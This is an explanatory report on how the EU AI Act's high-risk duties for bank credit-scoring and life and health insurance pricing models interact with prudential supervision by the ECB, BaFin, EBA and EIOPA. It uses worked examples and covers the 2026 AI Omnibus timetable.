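# How the EU AI Act meets financial supervision in Frankfurt

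## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the supervisors in Frankfurt

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act imposes stricter duties on systems that could do more harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans some systems and places the strictest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". Two uses of AI in finance are high-risk: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties for both uses to 2 December 2027.

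Banks and insurers already had supervisors when the AI Act arrived, so a single lending or pricing model can now fall under two systems of oversight. The Act protects the people whose loans or premiums depend on the model, while financial supervision protects the soundness of the firm. A scoring model that turns away reliable borrowers from one ethnic group may cost a bank very little and leave its capital intact, but it does the kind of harm that the Act addresses. A model that treats all applicants alike but underestimates how many will default mainly endangers the bank.

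The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) noted in a March 2026 opinion that a bank's credit-scoring model is closely linked to the internal model it uses to calculate its capital requirements. Different authorities may assess the two models, most likely at different times, and may give the bank conflicting guidance. The ECB thought exchanging information would help but would not remove the root cause.

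### Risk tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces. A firm that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported when the ninth ban began to apply. The second level covers high-risk systems. The third carries only transparency duties. For example, people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot, and synthetic images must carry a machine-readable mark. The Act sets no specific requirements for the large majority of systems, which fall into the lowest level. At every level, firms that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

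Whether an AI system is high-risk depends more on its intended use than on its technique. A bank may use the same kind of algorithm to score private borrowers, which is high-risk, and to forecast how much cash its branches need, which is not.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, where EU product law already requires an outside safety check. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including the two financial uses. A provider can exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. Scoring an individual borrower is profiling, so the exemption is of little use to lenders.

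### Provider, deployer and the main requirements

The Act divides its duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A bank that builds its own scoring model and lends with it is both. An insurer that buys a finished pricing tool is normally only a deployer. It becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use.

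The last case matters for firms that adapt general-purpose AI. Under the AI Omnibus, the original supplier must then give the new provider adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. The supplier does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that makes such a change anyway takes on the provider's duties but has no right to the supplier's help.

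The provider must ensure that a high-risk system meets these requirements:

- Risk management: the provider identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
- Data governance: the data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Documentation: a technical file must allow an authority to judge whether the system complies.
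- Logging: the system must automatically record events while it runs.
- Transparency: the deployer must receive instructions that let it interpret the system's output and know its limits.
- Human oversight: people must be able to understand the system, override its output and stop it.
- Accuracy and cybersecurity: the system must perform consistently at an appropriate level and withstand errors and attacks.

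The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how the system performs and keep any logs it controls.

No outside body has to approve a credit or insurance model before its first use. Article 43, as it appears on SpringLex, an unofficial online copy of the law, prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include the financial uses. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plans for later monitoring match the file. It then declares compliance "on its sole responsibility", according to the text of Annex VI reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. An authority may therefore first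 see a bank's scoring model after it has started deciding on loans, so oversight relies heavily on later checks.

### Checking a product and supervising a firm

Those later checks are called market surveillance, and they come from product law. The Act applies to AI systems the same EU regulation that authorities use to inspect goods such as toys and machinery. The authority checks an individual system against the legal requirements. Article 74, in the amended version on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, requires providers to give the authority access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. The authority can demand source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge compliance, and has either exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. If the system does not comply, the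 authority can order corrections, take it off the market and impose a fine.

Prudential supervision is broader and covers a whole firm for as long as it holds a licence, including its capital, managers, risk controls and computer systems. Supervisors are concerned with a model because it could cause losses or disruption. They can respond with measures that product law does not provide, such as a higher capital requirement.

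Article 74 makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that a regulated financial firm markets or uses, provided that the system is directly connected with a financial service. Member states may choose another authority if they ensure coordination. Recital 158, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, states that financial supervisors should have every enforcement power under the Act and can build market surveillance into their existing procedures.

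Combining the tasks spares firms a second set of inspectors, but the tasks remain different. The Act treats a bank as meeting some of its AI duties when the bank complies with similar duties in financial law. The ECB welcomed this rule because it prevents double reporting, but cautioned that prudential supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review AI Act requirements and pursue breaches of them. A bank could therefore satisfy a supervisor concerned with solvency that it complies with a banking rule, while nobody examines how the same practice affects applicants.

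Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that supervises banks in the euro area's supervisory system should report to the ECB, without delay, anything that may matter for prudential supervision. The ECB asked legislators for an explicit legal basis to pass information to the authorities that enforce the Act. The AI Omnibus left Article 74 unchanged, so the Act still provides only for information to go to the ECB.

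### Who sits where, and what each can order

The ECB, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, are in Frankfurt. BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, has two main offices, one in Frankfurt and one in Bonn. The Federal Network Agency, Germany's default market surveillance authority for the AI Act, is also in Bonn. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is in Paris.

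The ECB directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, including Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank. It can raise a bank's capital requirement, order it to fix its governance or risk controls, restrict its business, remove board members and withdraw its licence. It cannot enforce the AI Act. The ECB considers assessing conformity, identifying breaches and punishing them to be tasks for market surveillance authorities and outside its own mandate. It can still order a bank to fix a badly governed AI model, but only because of the risk to the bank.

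BaFin directly supervises Germany's smaller banks and most of its private insurers, and has comparable powers over them. Since 29 July 2026 it has also been responsible for enforcing the AI Act for financial firms in Germany. The Bundesbank does much of the continuous monitoring of banks by analysing their reports and inspecting them on site, but BaFin issues the formal orders. The Bundesbank has no such role for insurers. The Federal Network Agency remains responsible for AI systems that aren't directly connected with a financial service, such as software that ranks a bank's job applicants, but it has no power over a bank's capital or licence.

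The number of authorities overseeing a model depends on the firm. For a scoring model at Deutsche Bank, the ECB is the prudential supervisor and BaFin enforces the AI Act. BaFin has both roles at a small savings bank, with the Bundesbank's help, and at a life insurer, where it acts alone.

The EBA and EIOPA work mostly through other supervisors. They draft technical standards, which bind firms once the European Commission adopts them. They also issue guidelines, and a national authority that does not follow them must explain why. They can address a decision to a single firm only in narrow cases, for example in an emergency or when a national authority fails to apply EU law. The AI Act gives neither of them power to enforce it, so they influence scoring and pricing models by interpreting the financial rules that firms can follow to meet some of the Act's duties.

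The Commission's AI Office in Brussels has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or a company in the same group, also developed. The AI Omnibus makes an exception for high-risk systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their services. On that wording, a bank that builds a scoring system on its own language model answers to BaFin. If the bank buys the system from the model's developer, the AI Office oversees the developer, and BaFin oversees only the bank's use.

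### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The Act's requirements for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) started the process of postponing that date. The resulting AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Its recitals attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states being late in setting up their authorities.

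| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking synthetic content |
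| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit and insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The transition period for transparency covered only the duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and only for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, such as a bank's chatbot, had no transition period and has applied since August.

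For lenders and insurers, the rule on existing systems may matter as much as the new date. The high-risk duties will apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an old scoring model could stay outside them for years. But banks recalibrate such models regularly, and the AI Omnibus does not define how large a change must be. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, which is hard to apply to a model that never had such an assessment.

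Firms can begin part of the preparation now, because the AI Omnibus already allows them to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and no other data would do, and they must meet strict conditions on access, security and deletion.

Most of the standards that caused the delay are still missing. A system that conforms to an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, which helps providers that must assess themselves. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard for high-risk AI only in October 2026. That standard covers quality management, a duty that banks and insurers can largely meet through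 their existing governance rules, so it helps them less than it helps other providers.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Firms also need to know which of their systems are high-risk. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed on 19 May. It has one part on general principles, one on AI in regulated products and one on the uses in Annex III, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

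Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. A bank that departs from them would need a well-documented reason.

No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. For now, banks and insurers are classifying their models from a draft whose examples may still change.

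## A bank's credit-scoring model

A German bank builds a machine-learning model and uses it to decide on consumer loans, so it is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. The bank trains the model on its own past loans, using each borrower's income, expenses, debts and payment history, and whether the borrower repaid. For a new applicant, the model estimates the probability of default within a year. The bank lends if the estimate is below a fixed threshold and refuses if it is well above, and a loan officer decides the cases in between.

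According to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks use AI and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so they do not show how many banks use it to judge borrowers.

### Why the model is high-risk

Point 5(b) of Annex III, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) or to "establish their credit score". It exempts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Recital 58 explains that such scores can determine who gets access to money, housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and that they can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

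The example model falls under this point. The loan officer's role makes no difference, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends only on what the provider intends the system to do.

The draft narrows the category to credit that counts as an essential private service, which includes ordinary loans, mortgages and credit-card limits but excludes premium credit cards, margin lending and loans for leisure or travel. The heading of point 5 in Annex III refers to essential private services, but point 5(b) does not distinguish between kinds of credit. The Commission relies partly on recital 58 to draw the line, and a court might draw it elsewhere. The limit would not help the example bank, because a general consumer-loan model also scores people who need a car to get to work, and a system used for both kinds of credit is high-risk. A bank that claims to use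 a system only for non-essential credit must demonstrate this to the market surveillance authority.

Several tools around the model escape the high-risk category:

- A program that looks for forged payslips benefits from the fraud exception, even if its result later feeds into the score, as long as detecting fraud is its main purpose.
- A tool that only sets the interest rate is outside point 5(b), even if it uses the score. If one system both scores and prices, it is high-risk.
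- Systems that only value collateral, or only watch existing loans for signs of default, are outside too.

A model that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk either, unless the bank also intends it to evaluate people's personal finances. Under the draft, this remains true when the bank checks the creditworthiness of an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The self-employed are harder to classify. The draft counts them as natural persons even when they act in business, but it gives an example in which scoring a small-business owner only on business data does not count as evaluating a natural person. If a freelance designer has only one bank account, it may be impossible to separate personal from business data.

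A bank with an older, simpler scorecard must first determine whether it uses AI at all. The draft's chapter on credit scoring makes no exception for simple statistical models and refers to the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system. That definition requires a system to infer how to generate its output, so a scorecard whose points experts set by hand falls outside it. Logistic regression, a common scorecard technique, learns its weights from past loans, but the guidelines include it among established methods that can fall outside the definition when they do only basic data processing. They do not settle the case of a credit scorecard. In 2021 the ECB asked legislators to exempt regression and decision trees if people supervised them and their effect on the score was minor, but the final Act contains no such exemption.

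### One rating for lending and for capital

Under the CRR, a bank calculates its capital requirement either with standard risk weights or, if its supervisor permits, with its own ratings. In the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank sorts borrowers into grades and estimates how many in each grade will default and how much it will lose on them. If 3% of the borrowers in a grade default within a year and the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, it expects to lose about 1.5% of the money lent. Its capital must absorb the further losses of a very bad year, and lower estimates generally reduce the capital it needs.

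This gives a bank a reason to prefer optimistic ratings. Article 144 CRR counters it by requiring that the ratings also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk, which supervisors call the use test. A bank that bases its lending on overly optimistic ratings will lose money.

Recital 58 of the AI Act says that systems for calculating capital requirements under EU law should not count as high-risk. But if a bank passes the use test, its ratings also influence who gets a loan, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk.

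The European Commission's draft classifies each system by its purposes. A system meant for both lending and calculating capital is high-risk, even if capital is its main purpose, because point 5(b) exempts only fraud detection. A system that only calculates capital is not high-risk, and the use test alone does not change that. If a bank has separate systems for scoring and for calculating capital, only the scoring system is high-risk, even when one uses the other's result as an input.

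Banks and authorities must decide case by case whether there are one or two systems, by examining the components, objectives, inputs and outputs. The draft's general chapter treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so that firms cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system up. An internal rating that feeds into a credit score seems to fit that description, yet the chapter on finance leaves the rating model out.

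If the example bank uses one estimate for both lending and capital calculations, its whole model must meet the high-risk requirements. It could use separate models, but it would then have to maintain both and still convince its prudential supervisor that the capital ratings matter in lending. Banks that use the standard risk weights, as most small ones do, avoid this problem.

The draft also links the two sets of rules when a model changes. An IRB bank needs its supervisor's approval for a material change, and running the changed model in a test environment while the bank waits does not count as putting it into service. For models already in use when the high-risk duties start to apply, the draft treats the banking definition of a material change as relevant to whether the design has changed significantly. Banks already know this test, but it partly measures how far a change lowers capital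 requirements. A change could leave those requirements almost the same and still alter which applicants get loans.

### Which duties banking rules cover

The Act gives financial institutions three kinds of relief. For some duties, complying with financial governance rules counts as complying with the Act. For others, a bank must do what the Act requires but can use its existing procedures or records. The third is a narrower duty to report incidents. The table uses Osborne Clarke's version of the amended Act, except for Article 72(4), where it uses the text adopted in 2024.

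| Duty | Article | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17(4) | Financial governance rules suffice, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
| Monitoring by the deployer | 26(5) | Financial governance rules suffice |
| Risk management | 9(10) | Applies, but can form part of existing risk procedures |
| Post-market monitoring by the provider | 72(4) | Applies, but can form part of existing systems if protection is equivalent |
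| Technical documentation | 11, 18(3) | Applies; the bank keeps the file with its financial records |
| Logs | 12, 19(2), 26(6) | Apply; the bank keeps them with its financial records |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73(9) | Covers only breaches of fundamental rights obligations if other EU law requires equivalent reports |
| Data governance | 10 | Applies in full |
| Instructions for use | 13 | Applies in full |
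| Human oversight | 14, 26(2) | Applies in full |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Applies in full |
| Self-assessment, declaration, CE marking and registration | 43, 47–49 | Apply in full |
| Telling applicants that the bank uses the system | 26(11) | Applies in full |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | Applies in full, but can draw on the data protection assessment |

Banks get the most relief on quality management. Article 17 lists thirteen elements, from a compliance strategy to a clear division of responsibility among staff, and a bank that follows the CRD's governance rules counts as fulfilling ten of them. It must still take any harmonised standards into account, but the Act does not explain how much weight they carry for a bank that already follows the CRD.

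A bank's existing credit-risk procedures don't fully meet the AI Act's risk-management requirements, because they deal with what the bank may lose. Article 9 requires the bank to identify how the model may harm applicants, including vulnerable groups, and to test the model against thresholds set in advance. The bank can cover both kinds of risk in one procedure and one report if it adds the questions about applicants.

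The relief for deployers mentions only "the monitoring obligation", but Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to stop using a system that it has reason to consider a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the authority. These further duties most likely still bind the bank.

Article 73(9) still requires a bank to report incidents in which its scoring model breaks the law against discrimination, even if the bank already reports computer failures under DORA. These reports matter most for lending, because a scoring model could well discriminate illegally but is unlikely to injure anyone or disrupt a power grid.

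### Data governance and human oversight

Banking law also requires good data for rating models, but the test is mainly whether the data predict losses. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and that 4% of each group would default. The training data contain few borrowers from the minority, and the model predicts a default rate of 8% for them and about 3.6% for everyone else. The predicted total is 400 defaults, which is correct. A check of the whole portfolio would therefore miss the error, but a bank with a threshold of 6% would turn away most of the minority applicants without good reason. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the bank to look for such biases and take measures against them.

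The Act also requires the bank to identify gaps in its data. A typical gap is that lenders know whether borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If loan officers once turned away too many applicants from one district, the bank has little evidence the model could use to correct the mistake.

The ECB found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The ECB plans to follow this up in its work on how banks aggregate and report risk data. Meanwhile, banks have begun to inventory their AI systems and assess their own compliance.

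Human oversight requires that the staff who oversee the model be able to disregard a score, but an employee does not have to decide every application. Article 14 also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A loan officer who may override the score but has two minutes for each case would probably not provide effective oversight.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

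Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Most private firms are exempt unless they provide public services, but deployers of credit-scoring systems and of life and health insurance systems must always do the assessment.

Before the bank first uses its model, it must describe:

- the lending process in which it will use the model, and for how long and how often
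- the groups of people whom the model is likely to affect, and the specific harm they may suffer
- how staff will oversee the model
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, in this case BaFin, using a template that the Commission's AI Office must develop. Article 27 does not require the bank to wait for approval. If the facts change, the bank must update its assessment. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one it made as provider.

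EU data protection law usually requires a separate impact assessment for this kind of scoring. The AI Omnibus allows the bank to refer to that document or copy relevant parts into its Article 27 assessment. This saves some writing, but a data protection assessment may not cover everything Article 27 requires, such as the effect of a wrongful refusal on a family that needs to move.

### From the supervisor's review to self-assessment

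The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act would have had banking supervisors check banks' own credit-scoring systems. The conformity assessment of these systems would have been part of the supervisory review and evaluation process, in which supervisors regularly assess a bank's risks and set additional capital requirements. For the largest banks, this would have involved the ECB.

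The ECB objected in a December 2021 opinion and asked legislators to state clearly that it was not a market surveillance authority, because its task is to keep banks safe and sound.

Legislators dropped the 2021 proposal's link to the supervisory review. Under the current Article 43(2), the bank assesses its own model, and national authorities carry out later checks under Article 74. This respects the limits of the ECB's mandate, but applicants lose the outside check that the proposal would have provided. As in the original plan, banks can still meet some governance and record-keeping requirements by complying with banking law.

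### The EBA's comparison of the two sets of rules

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the Act with banking and payments law. Linklaters reports that it focused on creditworthiness and credit scoring. The EBA looked for provisions in financial law that correspond to the Act's duties for high-risk systems, chiefly in the CRD and CRR, DORA, the directives on consumer and mortgage credit, and its own guidelines. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors, support their cooperation with market surveillance authorities and contribute to the work of the AI Office.

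The EBA also found overlaps, such as cybersecurity, where the AI Act gives banks no relief. DORA already requires banks to protect and test their computer systems, but complying with DORA does not count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Makers of digital products do get relief, because their AI systems count as meeting those requirements if they meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

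The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) closed such gaps only for products. It lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where another law gives equivalent protection, but Recital 5 confines this power to the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on lifts and medical devices but not financial law.

Because the two sets of rules do not contradict each other, a bank can comply with both at once. Satisfying the prudential supervisor also satisfies the Act only where the Act itself accepts financial rules as sufficient, mainly for organisation and monitoring. For data and human oversight, the bank can reuse its tests and documents as evidence, but it still has to show that the model treats applicants properly. This is because a bank can forecast its total losses correctly and still treat a minority wrongly, as in the example of the 10,000 applicants.

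### What applicants can demand since November 2026

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, protects applicants before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Member states must apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They must not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The bank may therefore use data on ethnic origin to test its model for bias, under the AI Act's strict conditions, but not to score an applicant.

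If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand that a person at the bank intervene. The bank must then explain the assessment clearly, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the bank to review both the assessment and the decision. When the bank rejects an application, it must say without delay if it used automated processing and explain how to contest the result.

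The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. For consumer loans, the directive will therefore often matter more. Its rights apply to automated processing whether or not the system meets the definition of AI, so they also protect an applicant whom the bank scores with a simple regression, or with an old model that the high-risk duties may not reach for years.

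## A life or health insurer's pricing model

A German insurer trains a machine-learning model on its past policies and uses it for private health insurance and term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within an agreed period. The model uses an applicant's age, medical history, occupation and habits to estimate the probability of death or the likely cost of treatment. The insurer then decides whether to accept the applicant, which illnesses to exclude and what premium to charge. Like the bank, the insurer is both provider and deployer of its model.

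A lender must not use health data to judge a consumer, but this model could hardly work without it. The insurer may charge a person with a heart condition more because the expected costs are higher. The difficulty is telling these price differences from discrimination.

### What point 5(c) covers

Point 5(c) of Annex III lists AI systems intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. According to Recital 58, a badly designed system can infringe fundamental rights and seriously affect people's lives and health, including through financial exclusion and discrimination.

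The European Commission's draft guidelines apply the point to systems that do only risk assessment or only pricing, even though its text joins the two with "and". Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or on what terms. Pricing means the methods and criteria for determining premiums. A tool that only sets life insurance premiums is therefore high-risk, which is stricter than the rule for banks, where a tool that only sets interest rates is not.

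A system that sets premiums for a group can also be high-risk. The draft gives the example of a system that predicts a risk group's annual medical costs, then adds expenses and a profit margin to produce the premium each member pays. A system that helps design life insurance products is outside point 5(c), even if it recommends pricing models for certain customer segments, as long as the insurer doesn't intend it for individual cases. The distinction probably depends on whether customers pay the figure the system produces.

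Many insurers still price with older statistical methods such as generalised linear models, a form of regression that can learn from past claims how much each characteristic raises the premium. If the base premium is €20 a month and the factors are 1.8 for smokers and 1.3 for roofers, a roofer who smokes pays €46.80. In its reply to the Commission's consultation, the Actuarial Association of Europe asks the Commission to confirm that such models, and mortality tables, fall outside the definition of AI (summarised in Hadjistyllis, 2026, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*). The Commission's draft guidelines do not settle this. Their example of a high-risk life insurance system relies on mortality tables, but assumes that the system as a whole is AI.

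The actuaries also want classification to depend on how autonomous a system is and how closely people oversee it. That is hard to reconcile with Annex III, which classifies systems by their use, and with the draft's rule that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose.

### Products, claims and fraud checks

The draft sorts insurance products as follows:

| Product | Within point 5(c)? |
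|---|---|
| Life insurance, including term life | Yes |
| Private health insurance, even where public care is universal | Yes |
| Accident and sickness insurance | Yes, as health insurance |
| Private long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes |
| Personal pensions | Yes, in so far as they can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age |
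| Insurance-based investment products | No |
| Motor and home insurance | No |

The draft excludes investment products, but it also suggests defining life insurance by the classes in Annex II of Solvency II, which include policies linked to investment funds. An insurer that sells a fund-linked policy with a large death benefit cannot tell whether the exclusion or the definition applies. The example model is unaffected because it prices term life, which has no investment value.

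PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objects to the inclusion of personal pensions because point 5(c) does not mention them, and guidelines may interpret the law but not extend it. PensionsEurope also argues that the test of a person's livelihood in old age sets no clear legal boundary. The objection is weaker for pensions that an insurer sells as annuities, since these probably count as life insurance anyway.

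Claims handling is outside point 5(c) because, according to the draft, checking whether a claim is valid or how much to pay is different from assessing or pricing a risk. The draft acknowledges that the result may still affect how people benefit from their health insurance. For a patient, a wrongly rejected claim after an operation could be worse than a somewhat higher premium. The draft also doesn't settle cases where the two activities overlap. A system that examines a claim, infers that the customer concealed an illness and recommends cancelling the policy may be doing risk assessment, because that term includes decisions to revoke cover.

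Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection like the one for credit, so the draft treats a pricing system as high-risk even if it also detects fraud. A fraud tool avoids that classification only if it is a distinct system. The Commission justifies this with recital 58's general statement that fraud detection should not be high-risk. Insurers, unlike banks, get no assurance that a distinct fraud tool avoids the classification if its result feeds into the assessment. An insurer that passes fraud alerts to its underwriters therefore has more reason to keep the two systems separate.

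### Solvency II and the Insurance Distribution Directive

Recital 158 extends the relief for banks to insurers under Solvency II and to intermediaries under the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), which governs how firms design and sell insurance. The relief covers the same duties as in the bank's case, but different financial rules can substitute for the Act's. Like the bank, the insurer must still carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

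Article 41 of Solvency II requires a system of governance that ensures sound and prudent management, and Article 46 requires internal controls. Like the CRD, these rules mainly concern the firm. The IDD adds rules about customers. Article 17 requires firms that sell insurance to act honestly, fairly and in the customer's best interests, and Article 25 requires a process for approving products. The detailed rules also require the insurer to test its products, monitor them and document its decisions.

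An insurer can build the AI Act's checks for harm to applicants into its product approval process. But that process assesses whether a policy suits its target group of customers. A term life policy may suit that group well while the model wrongly rejects people who recovered from cancer long ago.

Solvency II also requires an actuarial function, which coordinates the calculation of the insurer's reserves and gives an opinion on its underwriting policy. The actuaries want the function's approval to count as human oversight under the AI Act. Approval by competent actuaries would be useful evidence, but it concerns overall policy. To meet Article 14, the insurer would still need underwriters who can override the model on individual applications.

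The draft applies its reasoning for IRB banks to insurers that calculate capital requirements with an internal model. But for life or health tariffs, it gives no equivalent of the banking definition of a material change. An insurer that updates its tariff as medical costs rise must judge for itself whether the change is significant enough to bring an old model under the Act.

### EIOPA's Opinion on other insurance AI

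For most other uses of AI, insurers must follow existing insurance law. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* of 6 August 2025 explains how this law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors, and it covers insurers and intermediaries. The Opinion creates no new requirements, and it is weaker than a guideline because supervisors who depart from an opinion need not explain why. But EIOPA bases it on Solvency II, the IDD and DORA, which are binding and which supervisors can enforce.

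EIOPA expects insurers to assess each system's impact and then choose proportionate safeguards. The assessment covers how many customers the system affects, how sensitive the data are, how autonomously the system acts, whether the insurance is compulsory, and the risks to the insurer's finances, operations and reputation. A machine-learning tariff for motor insurance would rank high, since it affects every customer and drivers must have liability cover. A tool that sorts incoming post would need only a simple assessment.

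For the motor tariff, the main expectations would be:

- Fairness: the insurer makes reasonable efforts to remove bias, and regularly monitors the results for different groups.
- Data: the training and test data are complete, accurate and appropriate, including any that the insurer buys from others.
- Documentation: the records of data and methods allow someone else to trace and reproduce the model.
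- Explainability: the insurer can explain the whole model to its supervisor and, on request, tell customers in plain language how it influenced a decision that materially affects them.
- Human oversight: the board is responsible for the use of AI, the compliance, audit and actuarial functions check it within their own fields, and staff receive suitable training.
- Redress: customers can complain if the system harms them, normally through the insurer's existing complaints procedure.

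The insurer remains responsible for a model it buys. If the supplier withholds details as trade secrets, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits or additional tests.

EIOPA allows complex models. An insurer can limit such a model to challenging and refining a traditional tariff, or it can apply tools that estimate how much each characteristic contributed to a result. It must document the limitations of those tools. If an opaque system has no suitable alternative, closer human oversight and stronger safeguards can partly compensate for the opacity.

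Fairness is harder to define. A forbidden characteristic can influence a price through a permitted one, which EIOPA calls proxy discrimination. It cites Commission guidance on equal treatment of men and women in insurance, under which a motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more such cars, because the difference is objectively justified by the risk. The insurer may not set the premium by the driver's height or weight.

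Statistical tests do not resolve the problem either. Suppose one group of drivers has average claims of €400 a year and another €500. An insurer that charges each driver their expected claims cost treats equal risks equally, but the second group pays €100 more on average, so the prices fail a test that requires equal average premiums for both groups. An annex to the Opinion acknowledges this conflict and leaves the choice of measure to the insurer.

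The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the AI Omnibus also permits the use of sensitive data for bias tests on systems that are not high-risk. A motor insurer can therefore use such data to test a tariff for ethnic bias, although the permission does not require the test.

### A motor tariff and a life tariff

An insurer could use the same algorithm, the same staff and much of the same software for both tariffs, but different rules apply:

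| | Motor tariff | Life tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules on AI | Insurance law as EIOPA interprets it | The AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, alongside insurance law |
| Extent of the safeguards | Depends on the insurer's impact assessment | The Act prescribes a full set of requirements |
| Before first use | Impact assessment and product approval | Also self-assessment, registration and a fundamental rights impact assessment |
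| Bias | Reasonable efforts to remove it | Duty to examine the data and take measures against it |
| Enforcement | Supervisory powers under insurance law | Also corrections, withdrawal and fines under the AI Act |

EIOPA's Opinion does not cover the life tariff because the Act lists it as high-risk, but the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. Solvency II and the IDD still bind the insurer. Supervisors have detailed guidance from EIOPA on AI in a motor tariff, but must work out for themselves how far to apply the same principles to a life tariff.

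EIOPA plans to examine national supervisors' practices in this area from August 2027, two years after publishing the Opinion. It also intends to analyse particular systems in more detail and may issue further guidance.

### How insurers use AI

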